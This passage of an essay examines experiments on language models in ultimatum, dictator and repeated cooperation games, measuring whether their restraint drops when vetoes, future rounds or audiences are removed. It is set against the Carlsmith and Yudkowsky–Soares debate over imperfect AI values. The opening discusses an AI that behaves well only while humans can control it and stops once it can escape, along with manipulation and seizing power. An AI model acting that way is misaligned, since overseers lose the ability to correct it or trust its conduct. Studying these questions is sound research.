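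Carlsmith makes the same point with programs that recognize cats in photographs. They label most unfamiliar photographs correctly, even though they can make mistakes no human would make and so evidently have a different concept of a cat from ours. He suspects that an AI can sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable with a less exact concept than it would need to create the most catlike image possible. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, without searching for the most honest one.

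On this view, it may not matter which of the four routes leads to an AI's good conduct, as long as the AI acts safely in the situations it actually meets. But if the doctor rules out treating patients by force and badly wants the farmer to live, she may manipulate him into accepting treatment instead. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, in which an agent barred from using one means to its goal uses the closest one still available. He also accepts that alien motives make behavior harder to predict, and he finds the prospect of relying on them extremely scary.

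In his next essay, Carlsmith names manipulation as a case where small differences matter more. People are unsure where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a superintelligence would have ways of influencing people that nobody has had to judge before. To handle these well, it would have to extend the concept of manipulation much as humans would on reflection. An AI with a slightly different concept, or one that extended it differently, could do serious damage while following its own rules. Carlsmith thinks obvious misconduct, such as killing people or escaping human control, is much easier to classify.

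Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered part of this in the online material for their book. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that only unusual cases can distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose odd drives merely coincide with helpfulness. In a companion answer, *If AIs are trained on human data*, they grant that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking. But they think an AI can learn everything about the word "kindness" that helps it predict text and still not pursue kindness.

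Their most direct answer to Carlsmith's comparison with cat photographs is in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* They argue that today's systems only occasionally meet situations very unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have so many new options. They compare this to modern food, almost all of which would have been extreme to our ancestors, whose tastes evolved before ice cream existed. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, so a capable AI would seek out the cases where its concepts differ most from ours.

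Carlsmith replies that the shift need not be so large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no chance to seize power, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that the unchecked tasks, where misconduct might succeed, would look like the checked ones. One reader of his essay objected that this similarity offers no assurance if the AI reasons about its goals. An AI that only wanted a high reward would behave well as long as people could control it, and stop once it was clever enough to escape.

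Carlsmith is right that an imperfect copy of a human value need not lead to disaster, and Yudkowsky and Soares do little to show which imperfections would. But his comparison with cat photographs is weakest for an AI with no peers. Engineers can show a program unusual cats and correct its mistakes, but they can't correct an AI after giving it the power to prevent correction. They can give it smaller opportunities to misbehave unpunished, which is like watching the minister when the courts punish her only a quarter of the time. How much they learn from this depends on whether the AI treats a small opportunity and complete power as the same kind of choice.

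## What models do when the other player loses the veto

A dictator game gives a model a very small opportunity of this kind, because the other player can't stop it from keeping the money. Comparing what the model gives in this game with what it offers in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the split, shows how much the veto mattered.

Suppose a proposer with ten coins expects the responder to accept one coin 30% of the time, three coins 80% of the time and five coins every time. Offering one coin earns the proposer 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 coins on average, offering three earns 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, and offering five earns 5. A proposer who cares only about money picks the three-coin offer from these options, but gives nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. If a player's offer falls in this way, the original offer was at least partly strategic. A player who gives five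 coins in both games may care about equality or may just be copying the even split. Neither calculation nor a fixed concern for equality predicts that a player will give more when the recipient can't refuse.

### Ten models with and without the veto

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games with five sums between 20 and 200,000 rupees. They told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, and asked it 150 times in each condition, for a total of 3,000 queries per model. The table shows the average share each model gave away across the five sums.

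| Model | Ultimatum game (veto) | Dictator game (no veto) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 15% |
| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 7% |

Two of the model names, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, may be wrong, because the identifiers listed in the paper belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

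The first five models offered more when the responder had a veto, which Polachek and colleagues take as a sign of strategic reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to pure calculation. As a dictator it almost always gave nothing, and as a proposer it most often offered 1 rupee, though it sometimes offered much more. In one case, with 20 rupees to divide, it wrote in its reasoning that people often reject offers below 20%, considered several amounts between 1 and 8 rupees, and chose 5 as safer. In another, it wrote that the instructions were steering it toward 1 rupee, alternated between that and what a real person would do, and again chose 5.

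A model of a calculating player should behave this way, because the risk of rejection is its only stated reason for offering more. But DeepSeek-R1 recognized the game and based its estimate of the risk on published experiments. It might judge the risk less accurately in a situation nobody has studied.

The other four are harder to interpret. Without the veto, GPT-5.1 gave 30 percentage points less when the sum was 2,000 rupees, but only about 1 point less when it was 200,000. Asking the same question 150 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how the model plays in general. Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave exactly half in all 300 answers when the sum was 200 rupees, and exactly a fifth in all 300 when it was 2,000.

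The size of the sum affected most models differently from people. In the Indian experiment that served as the human benchmark, average offers fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers also fell steadily as a share of the sum. But out of 20 rupees it offered about one, which is 5% of 20 and only 0.5% of 200. A model that always offers a rupee or two will offer a smaller share as the sum grows, even if the cost of a rejection has no effect on its offers.

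### Did the other five misunderstand the game?

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that gave more as dictators did not distinguish a game with retaliation from one without it. But a model that couldn't tell the games apart would give about the same in both, and Kimi K1.5 gave 35% in one and 5% in the other.

The instructions differed in more than the veto. For the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues kept a long argument from the Indian experiment that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Their dictator instructions include a much shorter argument that the smallest gift leaves the dictator with the most money. A model that accepted the longer argument would treat the veto as harmless and offer the minimum. With 20 rupees to divide, Kimi did this in all 300 answers, offering 1 rupee each time,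 so it seems to have followed the experimenters' description of the game.

It is less clear why these models then gave so much as dictators. The shorter argument may have been less persuasive, or the models may have treated the choice as charity rather than bargaining because the recipient was powerless. Experimenters could find out by including the same argument in both games, or in neither.

Small changes in wording mattered. Both sets of instructions began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request near the end of the ultimatum instructions, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 percentage points, as large as the difference between its offers in the two games. Sonnet 4.5 became slightly less generous and offered exactly 30% every time.

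The argument for low offers probably affected Opus too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models without such an argument. In a repeated ultimatum game, Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.5, offered between 40% and 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The argument may have affected people in the same way, since the Indian proposers offered 19% on average instead of the usual 40%.

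Models sometimes fail to anticipate a veto. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One of them chose a final plan, and all three voted on it. When the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. When all three had a veto, only 2 of 24 plans passed, and both benefited everyone. Proposers rarely offered plans that benefited everyone, so the veto protected the weakest group mainly by blocking harmful plans.

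In a later experiment, Ali had a Qwen model choose a plan after showing it everyone's payoffs and reminding it that it needed all three votes. The representative who stood to lose had just asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Two of the four plans would have done so, but Qwen chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games, far fewer than if it had picked at random. The representative vetoed the other 54 plans. When Ali added a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of games in which Qwen chose a plan that benefited everyone rose to 31.

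Qwen had all the facts it needed but did not apply them, like the models that correctly identified Mary as unaware of the mold but still predicted that she would report it. Kimi's low offers might have the same cause, but its instructions gave it a reason to disregard the veto, while Qwen's instructions stressed the veto.

### Why so many models give half

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models playing the dictator to divide something with another participant, using ten neutral wordings that didn't argue for small gifts. Most models usually gave half, and when they didn't, they tended to give more. A small Qwen model was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others did.

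Einwiller and colleagues also varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. One-line prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" mostly made little difference. DeepSeek's long prompt for its own assistant made several models more generous, including models from Google and OpenAI, while Anthropic's prompt for Claude had no clear effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Since the incentives were identical, Gemini must have been responding to the wording.

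Models may split the money evenly, or give away more than half, because people approve of those choices. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people rated an even split, a gift of 5, as the most appropriate choice for a dictator, and rated gifts of 6 and 7 above a gift of 4. Human dictators give about 28% on average, so a model that imitates their behavior should usually give less than half. If it instead imitates what people approve of, it should give half, and any errors should be toward giving more.

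Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, measured the preference for equality with a formula based on a 1999 theory by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a dictator gives away a share *p*, the value of the result to the dictator is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The number α measures how much the dictator dislikes having more than the recipient, and β how much the dictator dislikes having less. (Fehr and Schmidt used the two letters the other way round.)

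Below half, giving one more percentage point costs the dictator one point of money but narrows the gap by two points, which is worth 2α, so giving more is worthwhile if α is above 0.5. Above half, each point costs money and puts the dictator further behind, so nobody with a positive β should give more than half. Apart from random variation, the formula predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or exactly half.

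The estimates of α for eight models, converted from logarithms, lie between about 1.5 and 3.7. A meta-analysis that Cook and colleagues cite puts both human values between 0.4 and 0.5, so these models seem to dislike inequality far more than people do. The two exceptions were Llama 4 Maverick, which had an α of only 0.17, and Gemma 3, which so consistently gave nothing that Cook and colleagues could not estimate its values.

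The exact estimates of α, β and λ are unreliable. When the sum is fixed, each extra dollar the dictator keeps changes the gap between the players by a fixed amount. Choices then depend only on (α − 0.5)/λ and (β + 0.5)/λ, where λ is the amount of randomness in the model's choices, so many combinations of α, β and λ fit the choices equally well. The choices do show that α is above 0.5 for these eight models, but a model that had learned to write "half" would produce the same result without caring about equality.

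Changing a model's role is more informative. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise "Player A", it recommended giving about 1%. When they asked it to play as Player A, it gave about 44%, and when they described the game as between "you" and "me", it gave about 16%. The model could evidently identify the most profitable gift, so its larger gifts did not come from misunderstanding the incentives.

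Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount, and if the buyer declined, the trader still got the full market price. The payoffs matched those in their version of the dictator game, where the dictator kept everything if the recipient rejected the gift. In the disguised version, both Llama 4 models gave nothing, and other models also became more selfish.

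The phrase "divide a pot" may therefore prompt an even split. But the disguise also replaced the other player with a financial institution, and even a fair-minded person might see no reason to give a bank a discount. A better disguise would change the wording but keep a person as the recipient.

Some models' explanations clearly came from a different game, one in which the other player had a veto. Phi 4 justified giving away 40% partly on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, although a rejection would have left it with the whole pot. Gemma 3 made a similar mistake but offered almost nothing, describing its offer as a bet that the other player would accept. A model can therefore copy an explanation of restraint as easily as it copies the restraint, so its stated reasons are weak evidence that it has worked out the incentives it faces.

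### Offers above half

Models sometimes give away most of the money even when the other player has a veto. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested how six models proposed to split sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model. A larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, but advised a human in the same position to offer about 20%.

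Araujo and Uhlig call this pattern altruistic and suspect that it comes from training models to be helpful. But the models' explanations focus on the risk of rejection. In one, a Mistral model recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to be sure of getting something. This is a poor calculation, because a guaranteed $1 is better than an even split only if the responder would reject $5 more than four times out of five.

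Without a dictator game for comparison, we don't know how much these offers would fall if the other player had no veto. A large fall would suggest excessive caution rather than generosity. But caution can't fully explain such offers, because some of the dictators that Einwiller and colleagues tested also gave away most of the money, even though the other player couldn't reject the split.

The larger Llama model and Mistral Small 3.1 were much stingier as advisers than as players. An Assistant character that has learned to serve its users and to want little for itself would behave this way. It has no use for money, so giving it away may not require restraint. If so, its gifts are weak evidence of what it would do with something it did want. This explanation does not fit the Gemma model that Araujo and Uhlig tested, which in some conditions was more generous with a human's money than with its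 own.

### A direction that affects several games

Experiments on a model's internals can test whether its behavior in different games has a common source. Zhang and colleagues studied a small Llama model that gave away 46.4% in the dictator game when they didn't describe its character. This was much closer to the 49.1% it gave as a "generous" person than to the 22.1% it gave as a "selfish" one.

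To find the features behind this difference, Zhang and colleagues compared the two descriptions and eight variations on them, such as different sums or the words "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept 2,048 features that differed consistently, 0.024% of those they could measure. Then they ran the model with the generous description but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish one.

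Replacing a group of features that were relatively active when the model solved mathematics and reasoning problems cut the gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a group relatively active in tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive cut it by only 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of the remaining features cut it by 0.6. This is mild evidence that the model's gifts depend on more than a quick association with the word "generous". But features active during mathematics may represent quantities rather than reasoning about people.

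The direction that changed the trust-game investments described earlier combines the features from the first two groups. Shifting the model's activations along this direction also changed ultimatum offers and public-good contributions, which would be surprising if the model had learned a separate habit for each game.

The shared source may not be concern for others. Pushing the model in the generous direction also raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder, but a more generous responder should accept less. The direction might instead represent equality, or simply larger amounts of money, since all these changes were toward larger numbers. To rule out a general effect on numbers, Zhang and colleagues tried the same push on three short arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so a slight preference for larger numbers might not change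 the model's answers there, even if it affected choices with no correct answer.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model takes the veto into account. To test that, researchers could look for features that represent the responder's power to reject an offer and suppress them during an ultimatum game. If the offer fell to what the model gives as a dictator, its higher offer in the ultimatum game would depend on representing that power. If the offer stayed the same, the model might be responding to the game's name or to familiar phrases in the instructions.

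### What post-training may have changed

These experiments used assistants and reasoning models, so post-training may partly explain the even split. But post-training doesn't always make models generous, since DeepSeek-R1 gave far less than people do.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and cooperation. For each decision, they measured how closely the probabilities a model gave to the available choices matched what people chose. With each type of game counted separately, the base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained version in 22.

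The bargaining games are the closest to an ultimatum game, since players took turns proposing a division that the other could accept or reject. Base models won 75 of the 79 comparisons in these games. They also won about five times as often as they lost when both versions received identical plain text, so differences in prompt format don't explain the result.

Base models lost their advantage in predicting people when there was no history to react to. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on simple games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Binz and colleagues' finding that base models predict people better in almost every comparison therefore does not extend to all one-time choices.

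Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models predict how people ought to behave. Those predictions are accurate for simple one-time choices, where people often do roughly what theory recommends, but poor once people start bluffing and retaliating. It is unclear what this explanation implies for the dictator game. A player who wants only money does best by giving nothing, people approve most of giving half, and the average gift falls in between. Shapira and colleagues did not include a dictator game, so we don't know whether models would predict the gifts better before or after post-training.

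The study also measured how well models predict other players, which differs from how models play. A model could accurately predict that people reject low offers and still give half in every game when it answers as the Assistant. The people in the study were playing against language models, although the experimenters did not tell them this for certain, and they may have bargained differently than they would have against a human.

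A more direct test would give base models transcripts of people playing the two games, identical except for the veto, and have the models write the next player's offer. If the offers fell from about 40% with the veto to about 28% without it, the models would have either learned how much the veto matters to people on average or memorized the two figures, which appear in many published studies. Researchers would need to disguise the games and vary how much each player loses from a rejection, so that a model could not answer correctly from memory.

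## What models do when the future, the audience or punishment is removed

A responder can punish a low offer at once by rejecting it, but many of the sanctions that restrain people come later, when a cheated partner stops cooperating or warns others. Experimenters can remove these delayed sanctions by announcing which round is the last, making another round unlikely or promising a model that nobody will learn what it did.

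### The last round

Affonso's 25 models also played ten-round games, and every prompt stated how many rounds there would be. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over several games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
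| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, and in none in the tenth. The obvious difference in the tenth round is that its partner could no longer respond. Against a partner who plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, the highest-scoring strategy is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout or defecting from the ninth round on, and 14 for defecting from the start.

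Gemini's play therefore looks strategic, but game theory textbooks describe last-round betrayal so often that the words "round 10 of 10" may be enough to prompt it. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through the ninth round and then switched to writing about defection. A model that had copied last-round betrayal from textbooks could have copied the explanation for it too. A more informative test would leave out the round numbers and mention only that the partner emigrates tomorrow.

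GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. Theory predicts this when both players reason backward from the last round, but a player who treats every round as the only one would do the same. Affonso favors the second explanation.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the hardest to interpret. It may value fairness, which its explanations mention even in the last round. It may also have a habit of copying its partner, since it cooperated 92.8% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the partner had defected. If partners cooperated in 59% of ninth rounds, this habit alone would produce a cooperation rate of about 57% in the tenth. Or it may not apply backward induction to such choices, which Affonso says the experiment can't rule out.

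As with the minister, raising the temptation to defect could help show whether a model's restraint is a value or a habit. The four versions of the prisoner's dilemma offered a lone defector between 4 and 7 points, but Affonso's round-by-round figures combine the versions, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of temptation.

People cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds, according to the studies Affonso cites. Neither Gemini nor Opus matches that, so neither seems to reproduce average human behavior.

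These figures come from few games. The most capable models played only against scripted partners, once with each script in each game. Opus played 72 games in all, so its slight rise between the ninth and tenth rounds is a difference of one game.

A newer experiment suggests that the differences between models are real. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, again with scripted partners. Three older models, which played 702 games each, behaved in the last round much as they had in earlier rounds. The newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round.

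### When another round is unlikely

A game can also have an uncertain end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which two language models and ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They told the models to maximize their total score and gave them the probability that the game would end after each round. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

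| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs (again 5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperation can be stable only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Gemini played as a calculating player would, cooperating most of the time when the chance was 90% or 75% and almost never when it was 25%. It also mentioned the possible end of the game in nearly all the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled from the shortest games.

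GPT-4o mini cooperated more often when games were likely to end sooner, but its strategy may not have changed. In all three tournaments, it cooperated at least 99% of the time after both players had cooperated, and between 15% and 19% of the time after its partner had exploited it. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, three quarters of games ended after the opening move, on which GPT-4o mini usually cooperated. Its average rose because it had few chances to retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead describe the model as collapsing into unconditional cooperation.

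GPT-4o mini appears to have followed the same rule however likely the game was to continue. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but still cooperated, to build trust in case the game continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in the shortest games.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared models with people more directly by repeating a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. Some players knew exactly how many rounds they would play, while others knew only the chance of another round. The experiment included a single-round game described in both ways, either as lasting one round or as having no chance of another. The incentives are identical, so a player who responds only to incentives should play the same way under both descriptions.

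| | One round | 0% chance of another | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| Average of six models | 16.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |

People cooperated about equally whether a game was described as one round or as having no chance of another, and they cooperated more as another round became likelier. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 37.5% of games under the first description and in every game under the second. Zheng and colleagues think models may be responding to language about the future rather than to the incentives. For Claude 3.5, the difference is some of the clearest evidence of cue-copying in these experiments, although each single-round figure seems to rest on only 32 decisions.

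OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rarely cooperated, even with a 75% chance of another round. Cooperation can be stable in this game if that chance is at least (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 54%, so o1 had some reason to cooperate. But many of the models it played against usually defected, so defecting may still have been its best choice. At 75%, the average cooperation rate for the six models was fairly close to the human rate, even though one model nearly always cooperated and others hardly ever did.

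### Choices that go on record

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is a rough counterpart to the experiments on people without an audience. Five small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. In the public version, the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice, and that cooperating would raise its reputation score by one point while defecting would lower it by one. In the private version, the choice was anonymous and left no record.

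Making choices public raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the three reasoning models and by 3.9 points in the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning. The partner's reputation mattered much more. Cooperation was 53 points higher with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones in the reasoning models, and 37 points higher in the instruction-tuned models.

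A calculating player should care about its reputation only if it expects to play again. The public prompt mentioned future opponents, so the effect fits strategic restraint, although the experiment ended after one round. But the prompt also marked cooperation with a plus sign and defection with a minus sign, and a model might simply have preferred the plus. Jung and colleagues could check whether the restraint is strategic by telling models that someone who will never play with them, such as a historian, will read the record. That reader would matter to a player that wanted to look decent but not to a calculating one.

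When choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest reputation score, 5, than against partners with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners once their own reputations were safe. But the difference is small, and the same models usually cooperated more with partners who had better reputations. In a single round, defecting earns more against any partner, so a purely selfish player would also have defected against the partners who scored 4.

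### When models reason before they choose

Reasoning models seem to attend more to incentives than other models do, and this often makes them less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a single-round public goods game. Four players each had 100 points to keep or contribute, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the players. A player who contributed 100 points got back only 50 from that contribution, but if everyone contributed all their points, everyone ended with 200.

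GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

They then compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning, running each model 100 times per game. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

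| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning made a huge difference to the models from OpenAI and Google but hardly any to Claude. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected without it.

Cooperating less can also leave the reasoning models worse off. In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players ended with 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players ended with 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it shared in their contributions while giving less itself. But GPT-4o contributed less and less over time, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

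Li and Shirado took their title from Rand's experiment on quick decisions, but later tests on people did not reproduce its effect. Reasoning may therefore make models selfish more reliably than it does humans.

Reasoning also affected how models punished others. In one game, a model saw one player take points from another and could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the thief. GPT-4o did so 98 times out of 100 and o1 only 59. If o1 were typical, reasoning models would punish less as well as cooperate less, but DeepSeek-R1 punished the thief all 100 times despite never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. It also demanded at least 22% of the money on average in the ultimatum game. Greed can't explain these choices. R1 may have learned separately that prisoners defect and that people punish thieves, with no single motive behind both.

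### Does reasoning reveal a calculation or add one?

If a model can already work out which choice benefits it most but answers from habit, reasoning may only bring out what predictive training taught it. Or the further training that turns a model into a reasoning model may add a new way of making decisions. Li and Shirado's first experiment favors the first explanation, because GPT-4o became less cooperative when it reasoned, without any new training. It evidently could already calculate the benefit of keeping its points.

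That arithmetic is a reason to defect only if the goal is to earn more points. The instructions did not tell GPT-4o to maximize its earnings, and they described the best strategy as uncertain. GPT-4o sometimes added this goal in the reasoning steps it generated. In one trial, the fifth and last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Asking for a chain of reasoning may therefore have led GPT-4o to treat an open question as a textbook problem about a selfish player.

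The request to reflect may simply have suggested that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4o had contributed almost every time, so nearly any change to its answer would have lowered its cooperation.

Jung and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can have a skill and not use it. They had models play 30 rounds against scripted partners. Generous partners rewarded cooperation, while extortionate ones cooperated just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile, and took most of the benefit. The prompt told the models to maximize their total score, yet the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often considered only the current round. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, it reasoned, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns

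5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1.

The second amount is always larger, so Qwen defected. The calculation is correct for one round, but it treats *p* as fixed. Over 30 rounds, defecting now makes a generous partner less likely to cooperate later.

Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the highest-scoring choice in one round may not produce the highest total score. Qwen cooperated more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones by 53 percentage points before the reminder and 80 points after it. Its cooperation with generous partners became steadier, while its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed quickly, so the reminder did not simply make it more cooperative with every partner. The reminder had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, the only instruction-tuned model that received it.

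A single sentence is unlikely to have taught Qwen how reciprocity works. More likely, Qwen had already learned this but failed to apply it, much as other models correctly identify that a character is unaware of something and then predict her behavior as if she knew. But Llama did not respond to the reminder, which suggests that learning about reciprocity may not be enough, and that a model may also need training to use a reminder while it works through a problem.

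Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback made the models generous and that reasoning techniques made them greedy. They trace some of those techniques to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That origin is a weak explanation for the greed, because a chain of reasoning can be about mutual benefit as easily as about winning.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. To check whether models understood the incentives, de Melo and colleagues also used a *harmony game*, in which cooperating is the better choice for each player whatever the other does. The older models sometimes failed to cooperate even there, while the newer reasoning models cooperated almost every time. Reasoning may make models follow incentives more closely, so that they cooperate more when it benefits them and less when it doesn't. But the newer models also differ in size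 and training data, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

Reasoning seems to lead models to use calculations they have already learned, but it may also change the goal they use them for. None of these experiments included a base model, which would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could have it continue two versions of a story about a player, identical except that in one the player thinks through the later rounds before choosing.

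### Putting the sanctions back

If models hold back because it benefits them, they should cooperate again once other players can respond to their actions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told every model to maximize its own points, which sets *m*, the value a player places on restraint for its own sake, to zero. The experiment therefore tests whether models can calculate, not what they would do if they chose their own goals.

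In single rounds with no way to respond, the five newer models defected almost every time. These included Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off, so by 2026 some models no longer needed to reason at length to defect. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about a fifth of cases.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, one at a time:

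- **Repetition:** the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** partners changed every round, but each player could see what the new partner had done before.
- **Mediation:** players could let a mediator choose for them, following a published plan. The plan might be to cooperate if everyone used the mediator and to defect otherwise.
- **Contracts:** players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

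A contract can remove the temptation to defect. In their prisoner's dilemma, *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* were 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the partner with 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

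The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale where 0 is what they would get if everyone defected and 100 is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 23 | not calculated |
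| Reputation, with only the partner's own record shown | 32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Selection removed what little cooperation there was when the games had no mechanism to support it. Cooperation became nearly universal when they included repetition, mediation or contracts, because the models that cooperated under the right conditions earned the most. The models usually justified cooperating by their own interest, as expected from their instructions. This is good evidence that current models can work out when restraint is in their interest, at least in games that game theorists have studied for decades.

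Models cooperated about as much in repeated games when the chance of another round was varied between 70% and 90%. Tewolde and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that models are insensitive to how long a game is likely to continue. But with their payoffs, cooperation can be stable whenever that chance is at least 50%, so a calculating player would have had little reason to behave differently across the values tested. A chance below that threshold, such as 30%, would have been more informative.

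Reputation was the least effective mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be stable under all four mechanisms if players can see enough of one another's past and are likely enough to keep playing. Yet the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what a player calculating its payoff would do. Repetition requires a player to track one partner's responses, whereas reputation works only if strangers punish wrongs done to someone else. The models handled this indirect punishment poorly, although much of people's restraint in large societies depends on it.

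## What models do when given power over others

Most of the games so far remove one check at a time and leave the players otherwise equal. Other experiments make one model stronger than the rest by giving it a kingdom, a government office or control of a computer system. These are closer to the minister's position, although people still control every model.

### A king who moves last

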